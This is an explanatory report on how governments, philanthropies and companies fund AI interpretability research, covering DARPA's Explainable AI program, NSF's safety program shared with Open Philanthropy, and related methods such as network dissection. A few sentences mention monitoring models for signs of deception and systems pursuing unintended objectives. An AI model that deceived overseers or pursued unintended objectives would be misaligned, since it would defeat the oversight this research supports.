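# Government funding for AI interpretability research, beside philanthropy and industry

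## What interpretability research needs, and three ways of paying for it

Interpretability is research that makes the behavior and inner workings of AI models understandable to people. It is needed because of how developers build these models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so even its makers cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. Philanthropic foundations and AI companies are the best-known funders of this research, but governments have also paid for it through defense programs, science agencies and, in Britain, a state institute for AI security.

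### Reading a model's internals and changing them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Its internals are its parameters (the numbers learned during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while it runs).

When Gemma-3-4B-it, a small language model from Google, completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it gives Austin a probability of 92%. It may have identified Texas as the state and then found its capital, or it may have memorized the pairing of Dallas and Austin, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

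The language model Gemma has 34 layers, and after each one it holds a list of 2,560 numbers for every word of the prompt. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) decoded these lists with a "lens", a calculation that turns each list into the words it most favors. At the position of "Dallas", the word "Texas" already ranked high at the sixth layer, though it was not in the prompt.

That alone proves little, because a model can carry information that it never uses. So at layer 21 they removed the part of the Dallas activation that pointed toward Texas, added four times as much pointing toward California, and let the remaining layers run. The model then answered Sacramento with a probability of 89%. Changing a model's internals while it runs to see the effect is called an intervention. Over a larger set of such questions, swapping the state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer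 92% to 98% of the time. The state or country was also readable at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, but it took edits there to show that the model was not using it.

### Two words that governments have used

The Dallas experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that explains a model's behavior through the computations inside it. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that studies a model's internals and tests causes by intervening on those internals.

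Explainability, an older and broader aim, means giving a system's users reasons for its outputs, whether or not anyone examines the internals. A loan officer, for example, may be content to hear that income counted most in a program's decision to turn an applicant down. Popular explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME score each part of the input by its influence on the output. On the Dallas prompt, they might well correctly pick out "Dallas" and "capital", but this wouldn't show whether the model identified Texas as an intermediate step. The scores may also be unreliable. Different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which some methods proved insensitive to the model's parameters.

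*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that Apollo Research compiled for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, describes the history of interpretability research as three overlapping threads. One builds models simple enough to understand by design. Another, which grew as networks got larger, tries to explain why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic work came after these and studies how a model solves a whole class of problems.

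A government program's title is weak evidence of what it paid for, because governments have used both "explainable" and "interpretability". The US defense research agency DARPA called its 2017 program Explainable AI, while more recent programs tend to use the word "interpretability".

### What the research consumes

The Dallas experiment needed little computing hardware. The software runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, and each edit takes about four to six seconds. The main expense was the researchers' time, as it is in much of the field. At universities, doctoral students do much of the work, so a grant has to cover their stipends and tuition as well as part of a professor's salary.

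The time this work takes depends on the method. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that it took people a few hours to understand what its tools found, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Researchers have since automated parts of this work, though Barez and colleagues still consider human judgment essential. The cost also depends on the goal. Some researchers want methods that are useful for safety soon, such as monitoring a model for signs of deception, and will accept partial understanding. Others want a complete causal account of what a model computes, even at great expense.

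Computing starts to matter as models grow. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma's four billion parameters fill about 8 gigabytes. A model a hundred times larger fills about 800, so researchers have to spread it over many processors and record and edit activations across all of them. This work is as much software engineering as science, and Anthropic was advertising for research engineers alongside research scientists when it published its results.

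Interpretability research also needs access to models' internals, which money alone may not buy. Outsiders can study the internals of open-weight models, such as Gemma, because anyone can download their parameters. Many of the most capable models are closed, so outsiders can send in text and get text back but can't see the activations. Anthropic first did the Texas-for-California swap from the Dallas experiment in 2025, on its own closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zahedi and colleagues then tested the same example on an open model. Even with a larger grant, they could not have repeated the experiment on Claude without Anthropic's consent.

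A government might have more influence here than a foundation. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends research agreements between federal agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups. The agencies would contribute their knowledge of national security, and the companies and interpretability groups would help fix weaknesses found in joint testing.

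### How each source decides

Open Philanthropy, the philanthropic funder that shared a program with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, so earlier grants went out under the old name. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has given over $4 billion in total and began working on AI safety in 2015.

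It picks causes by how much is at stake, how little money they already attract, and how far more money would help. Within a cause, much depends on one program officer. As of March 2017, according to Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, senior staff had to agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more, and the last 10% needed only basic checks. Officers had this discretion so that they could fund work that had no easily demonstrable evidence behind it yet, as is true of much early interpretability work.

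The current procedure has more steps but is still quick. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a typical investigation as lasting one to three months and taking about 20 hours of the applicant's time. More than 99.5% of grants that pass internal approval receive funding. Grantees write no formal reports by default, but for most grants an officer checks in periodically, commonly every six months.

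In a company, a research lead asks for staff and computing from the firm's own budget instead of applying for a grant, and interpretability competes with everything else the firm could do. Anthropic describes interpretability as one of its highest-risk, highest-reward investments, in a portfolio that also includes real-time monitoring and work on its models' character. The lead has access to closed models and can change direction without asking an outside reviewer. The weakness of company funding is the incentive behind it. Coefficient Giving argues that competition pushes companies to underinvest in safety, because the rewards of more capable models come quickly and go to the company, while the risks are uncertain and fall largely on other people.

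A public agency has to wait for a legislature to approve its funding. The Federation of American Scientists' memo outlines how this would work for new American spending on interpretability. A White House science council names the subject as a strategic priority, and the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, tells agencies to plan accordingly. The agencies write budget requests, Congress votes the money, and only then can an agency invite proposals. These priorities are supposed to go to high-risk, high-reward research that industry is unlikely to do, because it may bring no immediate commercial return. Anthropic used almost the same words to describe research it was already funding. That makes the case for public money less simple than the memo suggests, although one company's spending is weak evidence of what the rest of the industry would do.

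Outside experts help NSF choose among proposals, judging each on two criteria that the National Science Board (2026), NSF's governing board, calls Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts. NSF also has program officers, and the board wants them to have more power over decisions, so NSF differs from a foundation partly in degree. The biggest difference is the rules its officers work under. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to its staff, describes some of them. A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of proposals and canceled review panels, the agency had lost many staff, and it still had to commit as much of its 2026 budget as possible by September 30, 2026. To keep up, NSF cut the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two and, in rare cases, let one of those come from its own staff. It also dropped outside review for workshop and conference grants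 of up to $200,000, but its Chief Science Officer still had to sign them to make sure that they complied with a presidential order on grantmaking.

Politics can change both the amount of government funding and the rules attached to it. In November, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators wanted a modest increase for NSF in fiscal year 2027, while House appropriators wanted a 20% cut, with a funding deadline on December 11. In May 2026, the budget office had proposed giving political appointees approval power over grants and letting agencies end active grants at any time. NSF planned to adopt these changes but backed off for now, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026). A lab that hires a student for a five-year doctorate faces this uncertainty. The justification for the heavier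 procedures is that the money belongs to the public. Wanda Ward, who led the board's study of merit review, said in an NSF announcement that the agency's awards should "show American taxpayers what they are getting for their investment".

### The forms that public money takes

The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* sets the legal form American agencies use for each purpose. The first three definitions below follow it. The fourth form can also bring in money from philanthropies and companies.

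- A research grant supports work that serves a public purpose, and the agency does not expect to take a substantial part in it.
- A cooperative agreement also supports a public purpose, but the agency does expect to take a substantial part.
- A defense contract buys research for the government's own direct benefit or use.
- A pooled fund combines money from several funders, and a single process decides where it goes.

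DARPA can use any of the first three, as well as a more flexible agreement called an "other transaction". DARPA says its contracts come with federal and defense purchasing rules, including cost accounting standards. Grants are not subject to those rules, but DARPA (2025) told prospective contractors that grants suit universities best and do not fit many of its programs, such as those involving prototypes or controlled information. A university lab with no contracts office may therefore find an NSF grant much easier to handle than a defense contract, even for the same experiment.

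Co-funding is any arrangement in which public, philanthropic or company funders pay for the same program. They can put their money in a pooled fund, or keep it separate and share only the call for proposals and the reviewers.

### Adding to other money, or replacing it

Suppose a foundation is about to pay for two doctoral students in an interpretability lab when a government grant arrives that covers both. The foundation might move its money to pandemic preparedness. Economists call this crowding out, where one source spends less on a field because another spends more. The foundation might instead take the grant as a sign that the lab is good and pay for a third student on top of what it had planned. This is crowding in, where one source spends more because another does. Or the foundation might send the money to a different interpretability lab, in which case the field as a whole loses nothing.

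Additionality is the research that happens only because of a grant. Suppose a foundation would have funded two students, but moves its money to pandemic preparedness because the government funds them instead. The government grant then has almost no additionality, since the students would have done the same work anyway. The agency's records would still list both students and their papers, so a list of results isn't enough to establish additionality.

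A big public program could lead Coefficient Giving to spend either less or more on interpretability. It favors causes that get less attention from other funders, so such a program could make interpretability look less in need of its help. But Toner writes that its staff ask whether a grantee would probably get money elsewhere, and that they sometimes fund only part of a request in the hope that other funders will join in.

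The two main questions about public money for interpretability are whether governments pay for different things than philanthropists and companies do, and whether their money adds to philanthropy or replaces it. The answers are probably connected, because a government displaces little philanthropic money when it pays for something no foundation was going to fund, such as a large shared computing facility.

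## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

Explainable AI, or XAI, was a research program that DARPA ran from May 2017 to 2021. It paid eleven teams to build AI systems that could explain their decisions to users, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. DARPA conceived the program in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers. It published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on August 10, 2016.

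David Gunning created the program and ran it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over. The fullest account of how it went is *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective in the journal *Applied AI Letters*. Its four authors were the two managers, the head of the evaluation team, and a contractor who supported DARPA, so they were judging their own work, though they are fairly open about what failed.

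### Why the military wanted explanations

DARPA designed the program around two imagined users. One was an intelligence analyst whose software flags items of interest, such as two trucks at a loading site, in huge collections of video, images and text. The software raises many false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which items to report and which to pursue. The other was an operator who sends an autonomous system, such as a drone, on missions. After each mission, the operator reviews why the system acted as it did, then decides which tasks to give it next.

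These became the program's two problem areas, "data analytics" and "autonomy". DARPA picked them because each paired a military need with an important kind of machine learning. The analyst's software learns to classify from labeled examples, while the drone learns by reinforcement, trying actions in a simulator and getting rewards for good ones.

Both users need to know when to rely on a neural network, but not how it works. DARPA argued in its budget request to Congress, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), that developers, users and senior leaders would have to feel confident enough to deploy AI systems, which required systems that could explain themselves. The money came from the Pentagon's budget for applied research, which funds work toward a recognized and specific need.

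In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha explain that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations, and because the teams were interested in the psychology of explaining. They add that early AI systems could print their reasoning steps, but users didn't find this sufficient. Mechanistic interpretability starts from nearly the opposite position, focusing on a model's internal workings rather than on what users need from an explanation.

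Fear of superintelligence does not seem to have motivated the program's managers. Gunning and colleagues recall that in 2015 the popular press was full of speculation about superintelligence and a coming "AI apocalypse". By 2021, they wrote, the apocalypse had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". One sentence in a closing section is weak evidence, but it fits the briefings and budget requests, which are about analysts, operators and missions. Open Philanthropy, which began its AI safety work in the year that DARPA conceived XAI, took such dangers seriously, so the two funders had quite different reasons for funding work to make AI understandable.

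### What it cost

DARPA's budget books give a figure for each year but no total for the program. The amounts below come from the 2018 book and from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). US federal fiscal years begin in October, so the first year's figure covers only about five months of work.

| Fiscal year | Amount (millions of dollars) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.09 | past year |
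| 2018 | 17.45 | past year |
| 2019 | 18.83 | year in progress |
| 2020 | 26.05 | request |

These figures add up to $73.4 million. The 2020 figure may be too high because it is only a request. For 2019, DARPA requested $22 million and received $18.8 million. A proportional cut in 2020 would lower the sum to about $70 million. But the program ran into fiscal year 2021, which the table leaves out. An estimate somewhere above $70 million seems reasonable.

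In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told prospective bidders to expect eight to twelve teams, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, excluding the psychology team and the evaluation. Charles River Analytics, one of the contractors, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or nearly $2 million a year, which is at the top of the range for a single team. It shared the work with Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and a small engineering firm.

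### Eleven teams and three approaches

DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions that a person can follow, but it is often less accurate than a deep neural network, which nobody can follow. Gunning's briefing charted this trade-off for different kinds of model, but the chart was "notional", meaning that it illustrated the assumption and was not based on measurements.

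The program hoped to improve the trade-off in three ways:

- **Deep explanation** changes or extends a deep network so that it learns features people can recognize, or generates explanations along with its answers.
- **Interpretable models** have a structure that people can follow from the start, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes.
- **Model induction** treats a finished model as a black box, tries many inputs, and fits a simpler model to the results. LIME works in this way.

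Only some of this work examined model internals. Model induction doesn't need to, and even deep explanation could avoid it. Gunning and Aha describe the option of training a second network to write explanations without identifying the features the first one used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update (Gunning, 2017), includes a sentence of the kind such systems produce: the bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. That description is true of the bird, but it may or may not be why the network chose the answer.

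Gunning wanted each team to combine a machine learning group with specialists in how people use computers. The table below summarizes Gunning and Aha's descriptions of the eleven teams.

| Lead organization | Approach | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Deep networks that justify their answers, partly by modeling what the user believes | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained system to build a causal model of it | Both |
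| UCLA | Graphs of a scene's parts, causes and goals, explained in a dialogue | Both |
| Oregon State | Small extra networks that summarize a game-playing agent's decisions | Autonomy |
| PARC | A model of human thinking that sits between a drone's controller and its user | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explanations of learned behavior, including the training data behind a choice | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Display of the visual evidence behind an answer | Analytics |
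| Raytheon BBN | Concept labels for single neurons, with heat maps and similar past cases | Analytics |
| UT Dallas | Logic-based probability models that users can correct | Analytics |
| Texas A&M | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Analytics |
| Rutgers | Training examples chosen to teach a user why the model decided as it did | Analytics |

The Charles River team used a method close to what researchers now call interventions. It probed a trained network to find how the network represented concepts that users cared about. It then systematically included or removed those concepts and built a causal model of the effects. The team demonstrated the method on a network that detects pedestrians and on one that plays the Atari game *Amidar*.

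### Network dissection

The Raytheon BBN team, which included Antonio Torralba of MIT, wanted a system that could answer questions about images and explain its answers in terms of its own neurons. This required knowing what individual neurons respond to, which can be labeled using an MIT method called network dissection.

The method applies to vision networks. Each unit, or artificial neuron, in such a network responds to some visual pattern and produces a map of where in the image the pattern is strong. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare these maps with labels that people have drawn:

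1. Collect images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept, such as "lamp" or "grass".
2. Run all the images through the trained network and record one unit's activation at every location.
3. Choose a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of that unit's activations exceed.
4. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of each image, x, and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call this set M(x).
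5. Compare M(x) with L(x), the set of pixels that people marked with the concept.

The score for a unit and a concept is the overlap between the two sets, added up over the images:

overlap = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The vertical bars mean the number of pixels in a set. The numerator is the number of pixels in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one. A perfect match scores 1, and two sets with no pixels in common score 0.

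In an example with two images, the unit is strongly active on 10 pixels of the first image, people marked 12 pixels as "lamp", and 6 pixels are in both sets. That means 10 + 12 − 6 = 16 pixels are in at least one set. In the second image, the unit is strongly active on 4 pixels, people marked 8 as "lamp", and 2 are in both sets, so 10 are in at least one. The overlap score is (6 + 2) ÷ (16 + 10), or about 0.31. If no other concept scores higher, the unit gets the label "lamp".

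Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a unit passes when only one in twenty of the pixels in the combined area belongs to both sets, so the name "lamp detector" can overstate how well a unit matches lamps. A good score also doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognize lamps. The Dallas experiment had the same problem.

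The Raytheon BBN system could use labels like these to turn the neurons active during a decision into a sentence. Gunning and Aha's example is "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The team also planned an "audit trail" that would trace the most strongly activated path through the network for a given output, although strong activation only suggests what caused the output.

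DARPA's share of the credit for network dissection is doubtful. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that techniques for linking concepts to parts of a network already existed when the agency designed the program, and Bau and colleagues released their paper in April 2017, a month before the XAI teams started. DARPA's money therefore made more difference to the work that followed.

The managers list both network dissection and GAN dissection among the techniques that teams explored. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) applied the labels to units in networks that generate images. When they switched off the units that matched "tree", trees disappeared from the generated pictures. This is much better evidence than the match alone that the units do what their labels suggest.

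### Testing explanations on people

The Naval Research Laboratory was responsible for evaluating whether any of these explanations worked. Gunning and Aha rejected automatic scoring of explanations. They considered an explanation effective if it helped a person, so the teams had to run psychological experiments.

The laboratory set out four conditions for the first round. People would do a task using the system with full explanations, partial explanations, or none, or using a state-of-the-art system that couldn't produce explanations. The last condition matters because a system might produce good explanations and still perform worse than the one it replaces.

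The teams could then ask people whether an explanation was clear and useful, or have them predict what the system would do in a new situation. They could also check whether people did the task better and whether they had what DARPA called appropriate trust, which means knowing when to rely on the system and when not to.

The program had three main rounds of evaluation. Gunning and colleagues reported about 12,700 participants across all the user studies. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or over video. The other 10,800 or so worked by themselves, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Under Pentagon policy, a local ethics board and then a defense office reviewed every study.

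The user testing was a serious effort, but 85% of the participants were unsupervised, and an online worker is a poor substitute for an analyst who is accountable for a report. Gunning had planned to use "surrogate users" from the start, though the PARC team intended to test its system with drone operators and analysts.

In the program's final year, Eric Vorm's evaluation team at the laboratory developed an "explanation scoring system" to grade the user studies. It checked whether elements of a study such as its task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis were appropriate and robust. The score measured how well a study was designed to find out whether an explanation helped, so a study of a useless explanation could still score highly.

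Gunning and Aha mention early studies by the SRI team in which explanations substantially improved people's performance. The managers also found that explainability sometimes improved a system's accuracy, contrary to their starting assumption. They suggest that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information about the task, which helps it learn better features. They add that this may not always be true and that a lot of work remains to establish when it is.

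### What DARPA dropped

The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Its original assignment was to summarize theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model, and check the model against the other teams' results. Such a model would have predicted how well an explanation would work before anyone tested it, which could have made many user studies unnecessary.

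The managers concede that building a computational model to predict how well explanations work was "a bridge too far". The team produced descriptive models instead. One is a diagram in which an explanation changes the user's mental picture of the system, which affects how well the user performs and how much they trust the system. The managers consider these models critical to the design of the user studies, but the models still can't predict how well a particular explanation will work. As late as March 2019, DARPA was telling Congress that the computational model would be better able to make such predictions in 2020.

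DARPA also dropped its plan to test the teams on common problems. Under the original plan, each team would demonstrate its system on problems of its own for 18 months, then on shared problems set by the evaluator for the next 30. Gunning had asked bidders to avoid problems tailored to a single project and to consider ones that might grow into an open international competition.

According to the managers, it soon became clear that exploring many approaches across many domains would be more valuable. That is a fair argument for an immature field, where a shared test can push everyone toward the same narrow goal. But eleven teams with different systems, tasks and participants can't show which approach works best, a drawback the managers don't discuss. The scoring system made the studies more rigorous, but their results still weren't comparable, and finding the best approach was a large part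 of the second phase's purpose.

The program did not find an explanation method that works for everyone. Gunning and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has to explain a diagnosis to another doctor, a patient and a review board, each of whom needs a different explanation. The researchers judged that a system able to adapt to such a range of users was still well beyond the state of the art.

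DARPA got the software collection it had planned. The XAITK website, the program's public toolkit, gathers the teams' code, papers and reports. The agency had hoped others would refine the software for defense or commercial use.

DARPA described another program, Assured Autonomy, as an outgrowth of XAI. Assured Autonomy sought safety guarantees for systems that learn, and by fiscal year 2019 its budget was $17.5 million, nearly as large as XAI's. It addressed the same concern about trusting a drone, but by trying to prove limits on the drone's behavior.

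### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other, and critics of explainability research have argued that many of the field's tests measure only plausibility.

Saliency maps, the best-known case, are heat maps that mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a decision. Several XAI teams worked on them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods for producing these maps by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the network's reasoning should change a great deal.

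The maps from two of the methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the researchers randomized the higher layers. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. People may well find them convincing because they neatly outline the object in the picture.

This doesn't discredit all of the program's heat maps. The Raytheon BBN team listed plain Grad-CAM, which passed the test, among its methods. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network's parameters, not that it correctly explains the network's decision.

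Trust is an even weaker sign that an explanation is faithful. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint accuracy of person and machine. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, found that people's ratings of a system, including how much they trusted it, did not predict how well they performed with it.

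DARPA has a partial defense. It asked for appropriate trust from the beginning, so an analyst who trusted a system more when it was wrong would have counted as a failure. Two of its other measures are also better than ratings. One was whether an explanation helped people predict what a system would do in new situations, and an explanation that does this has probably captured something real about the system. The other was performance on the task, which is worth improving whatever the reason for the improvement.

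The managers' own summary is less careful. They call user studies "the gold standard for assessing explanations", three years after Adebayo and colleagues showed that a test on the model itself could expose faulty saliency maps that look fine to a viewer. They also call a Berkeley result intriguing because it found that people trust a system more when it can take their advice, but they don't mention whether the system deserved the extra trust.

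User studies were the right way to find out whether an explanation helps an analyst, and the military would have little use for a perfectly faithful explanation that no analyst could read. But user studies can't replace tests of the model. Suppose a drone avoids a road because of a shadow, while its explanation mentions a vehicle that was also there. The operator will predict the drone's behavior correctly in every test where the shadow and vehicle appear together. The explanation will fail when the operator most needs it, on the first mission where only one of them appears.

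### What later researchers kept

Researchers continued to label the parts of networks with human concepts after the program ended. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and scored each description by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. As in network dissection, a good label is one that matches the activations, but GPT-4 does the labeling that people once did by hand.

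The focus on single units has held up less well. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them. Researchers now often look instead for directions, which are patterns spread across many units. The Texas-for-California edit in the Dallas experiment changed one such direction.

The Charles River team and GAN dissection both used interventions, which have since become the usual way to test whether a label is meaningful. The program is also linked to later work through David Bau, lead author on both dissection papers, who went on to run an interpretability lab with public and philanthropic money.

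Mechanistic researchers adopted much less of the program's psychology. They mostly test an explanation on the model, and rarely recruit thousands of people to see whether it helps them make decisions. DARPA returned to the field in 2026 with its AI Forge program. The user studies from the Explainable AI program remain relevant to any agency that wants analysts or operators to act on what interpretability researchers find.

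## National Science Foundation research grants, and the program it shared with Open Philanthropy

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine. Most NSF grants start from a professor's idea, whereas DARPA picks a military problem and hires teams to work on it. Several of these NSF grants have paid for interpretability research. In 2023, NSF also started a program on AI safety with money from Open Philanthropy. The program's call for proposals mentioned interpretability, but NSF did not describe any of the first eleven projects as interpretability research.

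### From a proposal to a grant

NSF begins by publishing a solicitation, which states what it wants to fund, how much it will pay and when proposals are due. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the solicitation for NSF's program with Open Philanthropy, follows the usual process. A university submits a proposal on a professor's behalf, with up to 15 pages describing the project. An NSF program officer then chooses outside experts to review it, usually three to ten under the rules of the time.

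The reviewers advise the program officer, who weighs their comments and makes a recommendation. A division director accepts or rejects it, and a grants officer checks the finances and signs the award. NSF tries to answer within six months, so it is usually slower than Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. NSF sends applicants the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names, even if it turns them down. Grant recipients must file a report every year, a final report, and a short account of their results for the public.

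NSF's grants are small by the standards of DARPA's Explainable AI program. In NSF's 2026 *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)* competition, each award totaled between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Grants to a single professor are often near the bottom of that range and may have to last five years.

### Who paid for the safety program, and who decided

NSF opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program on February 27, 2023. A learning-enabled system is any system with machine learning inside it, such as a self-driving car or software that helps doctors choose treatments. The program had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of the two fiscal years. It expected to make about nine awards a year, of two kinds:

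- **Foundation projects** could receive up to $800,000 over as many as three years, with at most five awards per deadline.
- **Synergy projects** could receive up to $1.5 million over as many as four years, with at most four awards per deadline. They had to include experiments on a real learning-enabled system.

Five of the first kind and four of the second, all at the maximum, would cost exactly $10 million.

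Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. The solicitation also lists Good Ventures as a partner, but this was probably a single contribution, because Good Ventures usually funded the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. The solicitation does not break down the planned budget of $20 million. If that total included the private money, philanthropy covered a quarter of it and NSF the other $15 million. Private partners sometimes cover a larger share. In NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, the agency and the Simons Foundation each offered up to $20 million for as many as two institutes.

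According to the solicitation, the program built on the joint goals of the three partners, although its four program officers all worked for NSF. It's hard to tell how much of the text reflects Open Philanthropy's views. One of the solicitation's examples of unsafe behavior is a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". That worry was probably more familiar to the AI safety researchers Open Philanthropy funded than to most engineers working on aircraft or power grids.

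NSF alone ran the reviews and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read the proposals, the anonymous reviews and the panels' summaries. They also received the grantees' reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid.

Open Philanthropy helped set the program's goals but had no vote on who got the money. This was a considerable concession from a funder that normally gives its own officers wide discretion. How much its $5 million added also depends on whether NSF would have run the program without it, which is not clear from the solicitation or the grant page.

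### Why interpretability was an awkward fit

The solicitation's description of interpretability would suit most mechanistic researchers. It covers methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to find unexpected behavior that testing a model from the outside would miss. But the solicitation describes such methods as necessary for safety only "in some instances", and the program's other conditions made them harder to propose.

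Every proposal had to precisely define safety for the whole system and state the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe. It also had to propose a technique for determining how far the system met that standard, and a plan to validate the technique. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section on any of these points.

A control engineer can meet these conditions fairly naturally. The engineer might propose to show that a drone will never come within two meters of a person as long as the wind stays below a certain speed, then test this in a simulator and on a real drone. The Dallas experiment is much harder to present this way because it isn't obvious what safety property it would establish, or for which system. Interpretability might contribute one part of a safety argument, but a researcher who only wanted to understand a model would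 have struggled to write the proposal.

The program also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out one of the more practical uses of interpretability. When the program's investigators met other safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, interpretability came up mainly as a defense against attacks. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) explains that researchers who identify the "circuits" (parts of a model that work together) behind a harmful behavior can learn which inputs might trigger it. An attacker could use the same knowledge. The participants also noted that interpretability findings were hard to generalize across models and tasks, and that some studies did not go beyond toy examples.

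Most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended), or research on computers that control physical machinery. The organizers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models to the workshop to broaden the discussion. The solicitation may have attracted control researchers because its conditions suited them, or NSF's reviewers may have preferred their proposals. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the rejected proposals, which NSF keeps confidential.

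### What the program funded

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, slightly more money and slightly more projects than it had planned. Most of the projects dealt with robots, vehicles or other autonomous systems. A Princeton group proposed to monitor a robot's actions and intervene when they became unsafe. Researchers at the University of Virginia wanted to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems.

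Two projects studied AI that generates text or other sequences. One, at Harvard, sought theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behavior. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aimed to verify and enforce safety constraints on what such systems produce.

The University of Wisconsin-Madison project aimed to detect inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Methods for this often use a network's activations, so the project may have involved model internals. But their purpose is to flag unfamiliar inputs, which they can do well without anyone understanding the network.

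The second round's awards are harder to count. If NSF made the nine it planned, the program funded about 20 projects in all. The second round probably included CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, which combines systems that plan using a model of their surroundings with systems that learn by trial and error. *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, by Peng, Shi and Yang, describes what appears to be another project from that round, on failures in a self-driving car's model, hardware and operating system. Neither project concerns interpretability, though one of the others might.

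NSF does not appear to have renewed the program. The solicitation covered only two years, and NSF has since archived the program's page. Some of the research continues. One grant from the partnership, worth up to $400,000, pays for tests on small autonomous cars and runs until July 31, 2027, according to NSF. A four-year project from the second round could last until 2028.

The workshop's participants wanted government support to continue. They argued that companies give safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into revenue, and that safety is therefore a good subject for publicly funded academic research. Coefficient Giving makes a similar argument for philanthropy, so the argument is a stronger case for funding from outside industry than for government funding specifically.

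### Ordinary grants for interpretability

Interpretability researchers can also apply through NSF's regular competitions, which don't require them to promise a safe system. The three grants below are examples, and their sum is not an estimate of NSF's spending on interpretability.

| Recipient | Amount | Dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziyu Yao, George Mason University | $674,100 | Five years; the university reported it in July 2026 | Explain how language models write computer code |
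| Zhengming Ding, Tulane University | $597,729 (estimated total) | July 2026 to June 2031 | Build models around concepts that people can recognize |
| Xi Peng, University of Delaware | $599,000 | Reported in October 2024 | Build AI that can justify its predictions with scientific evidence |

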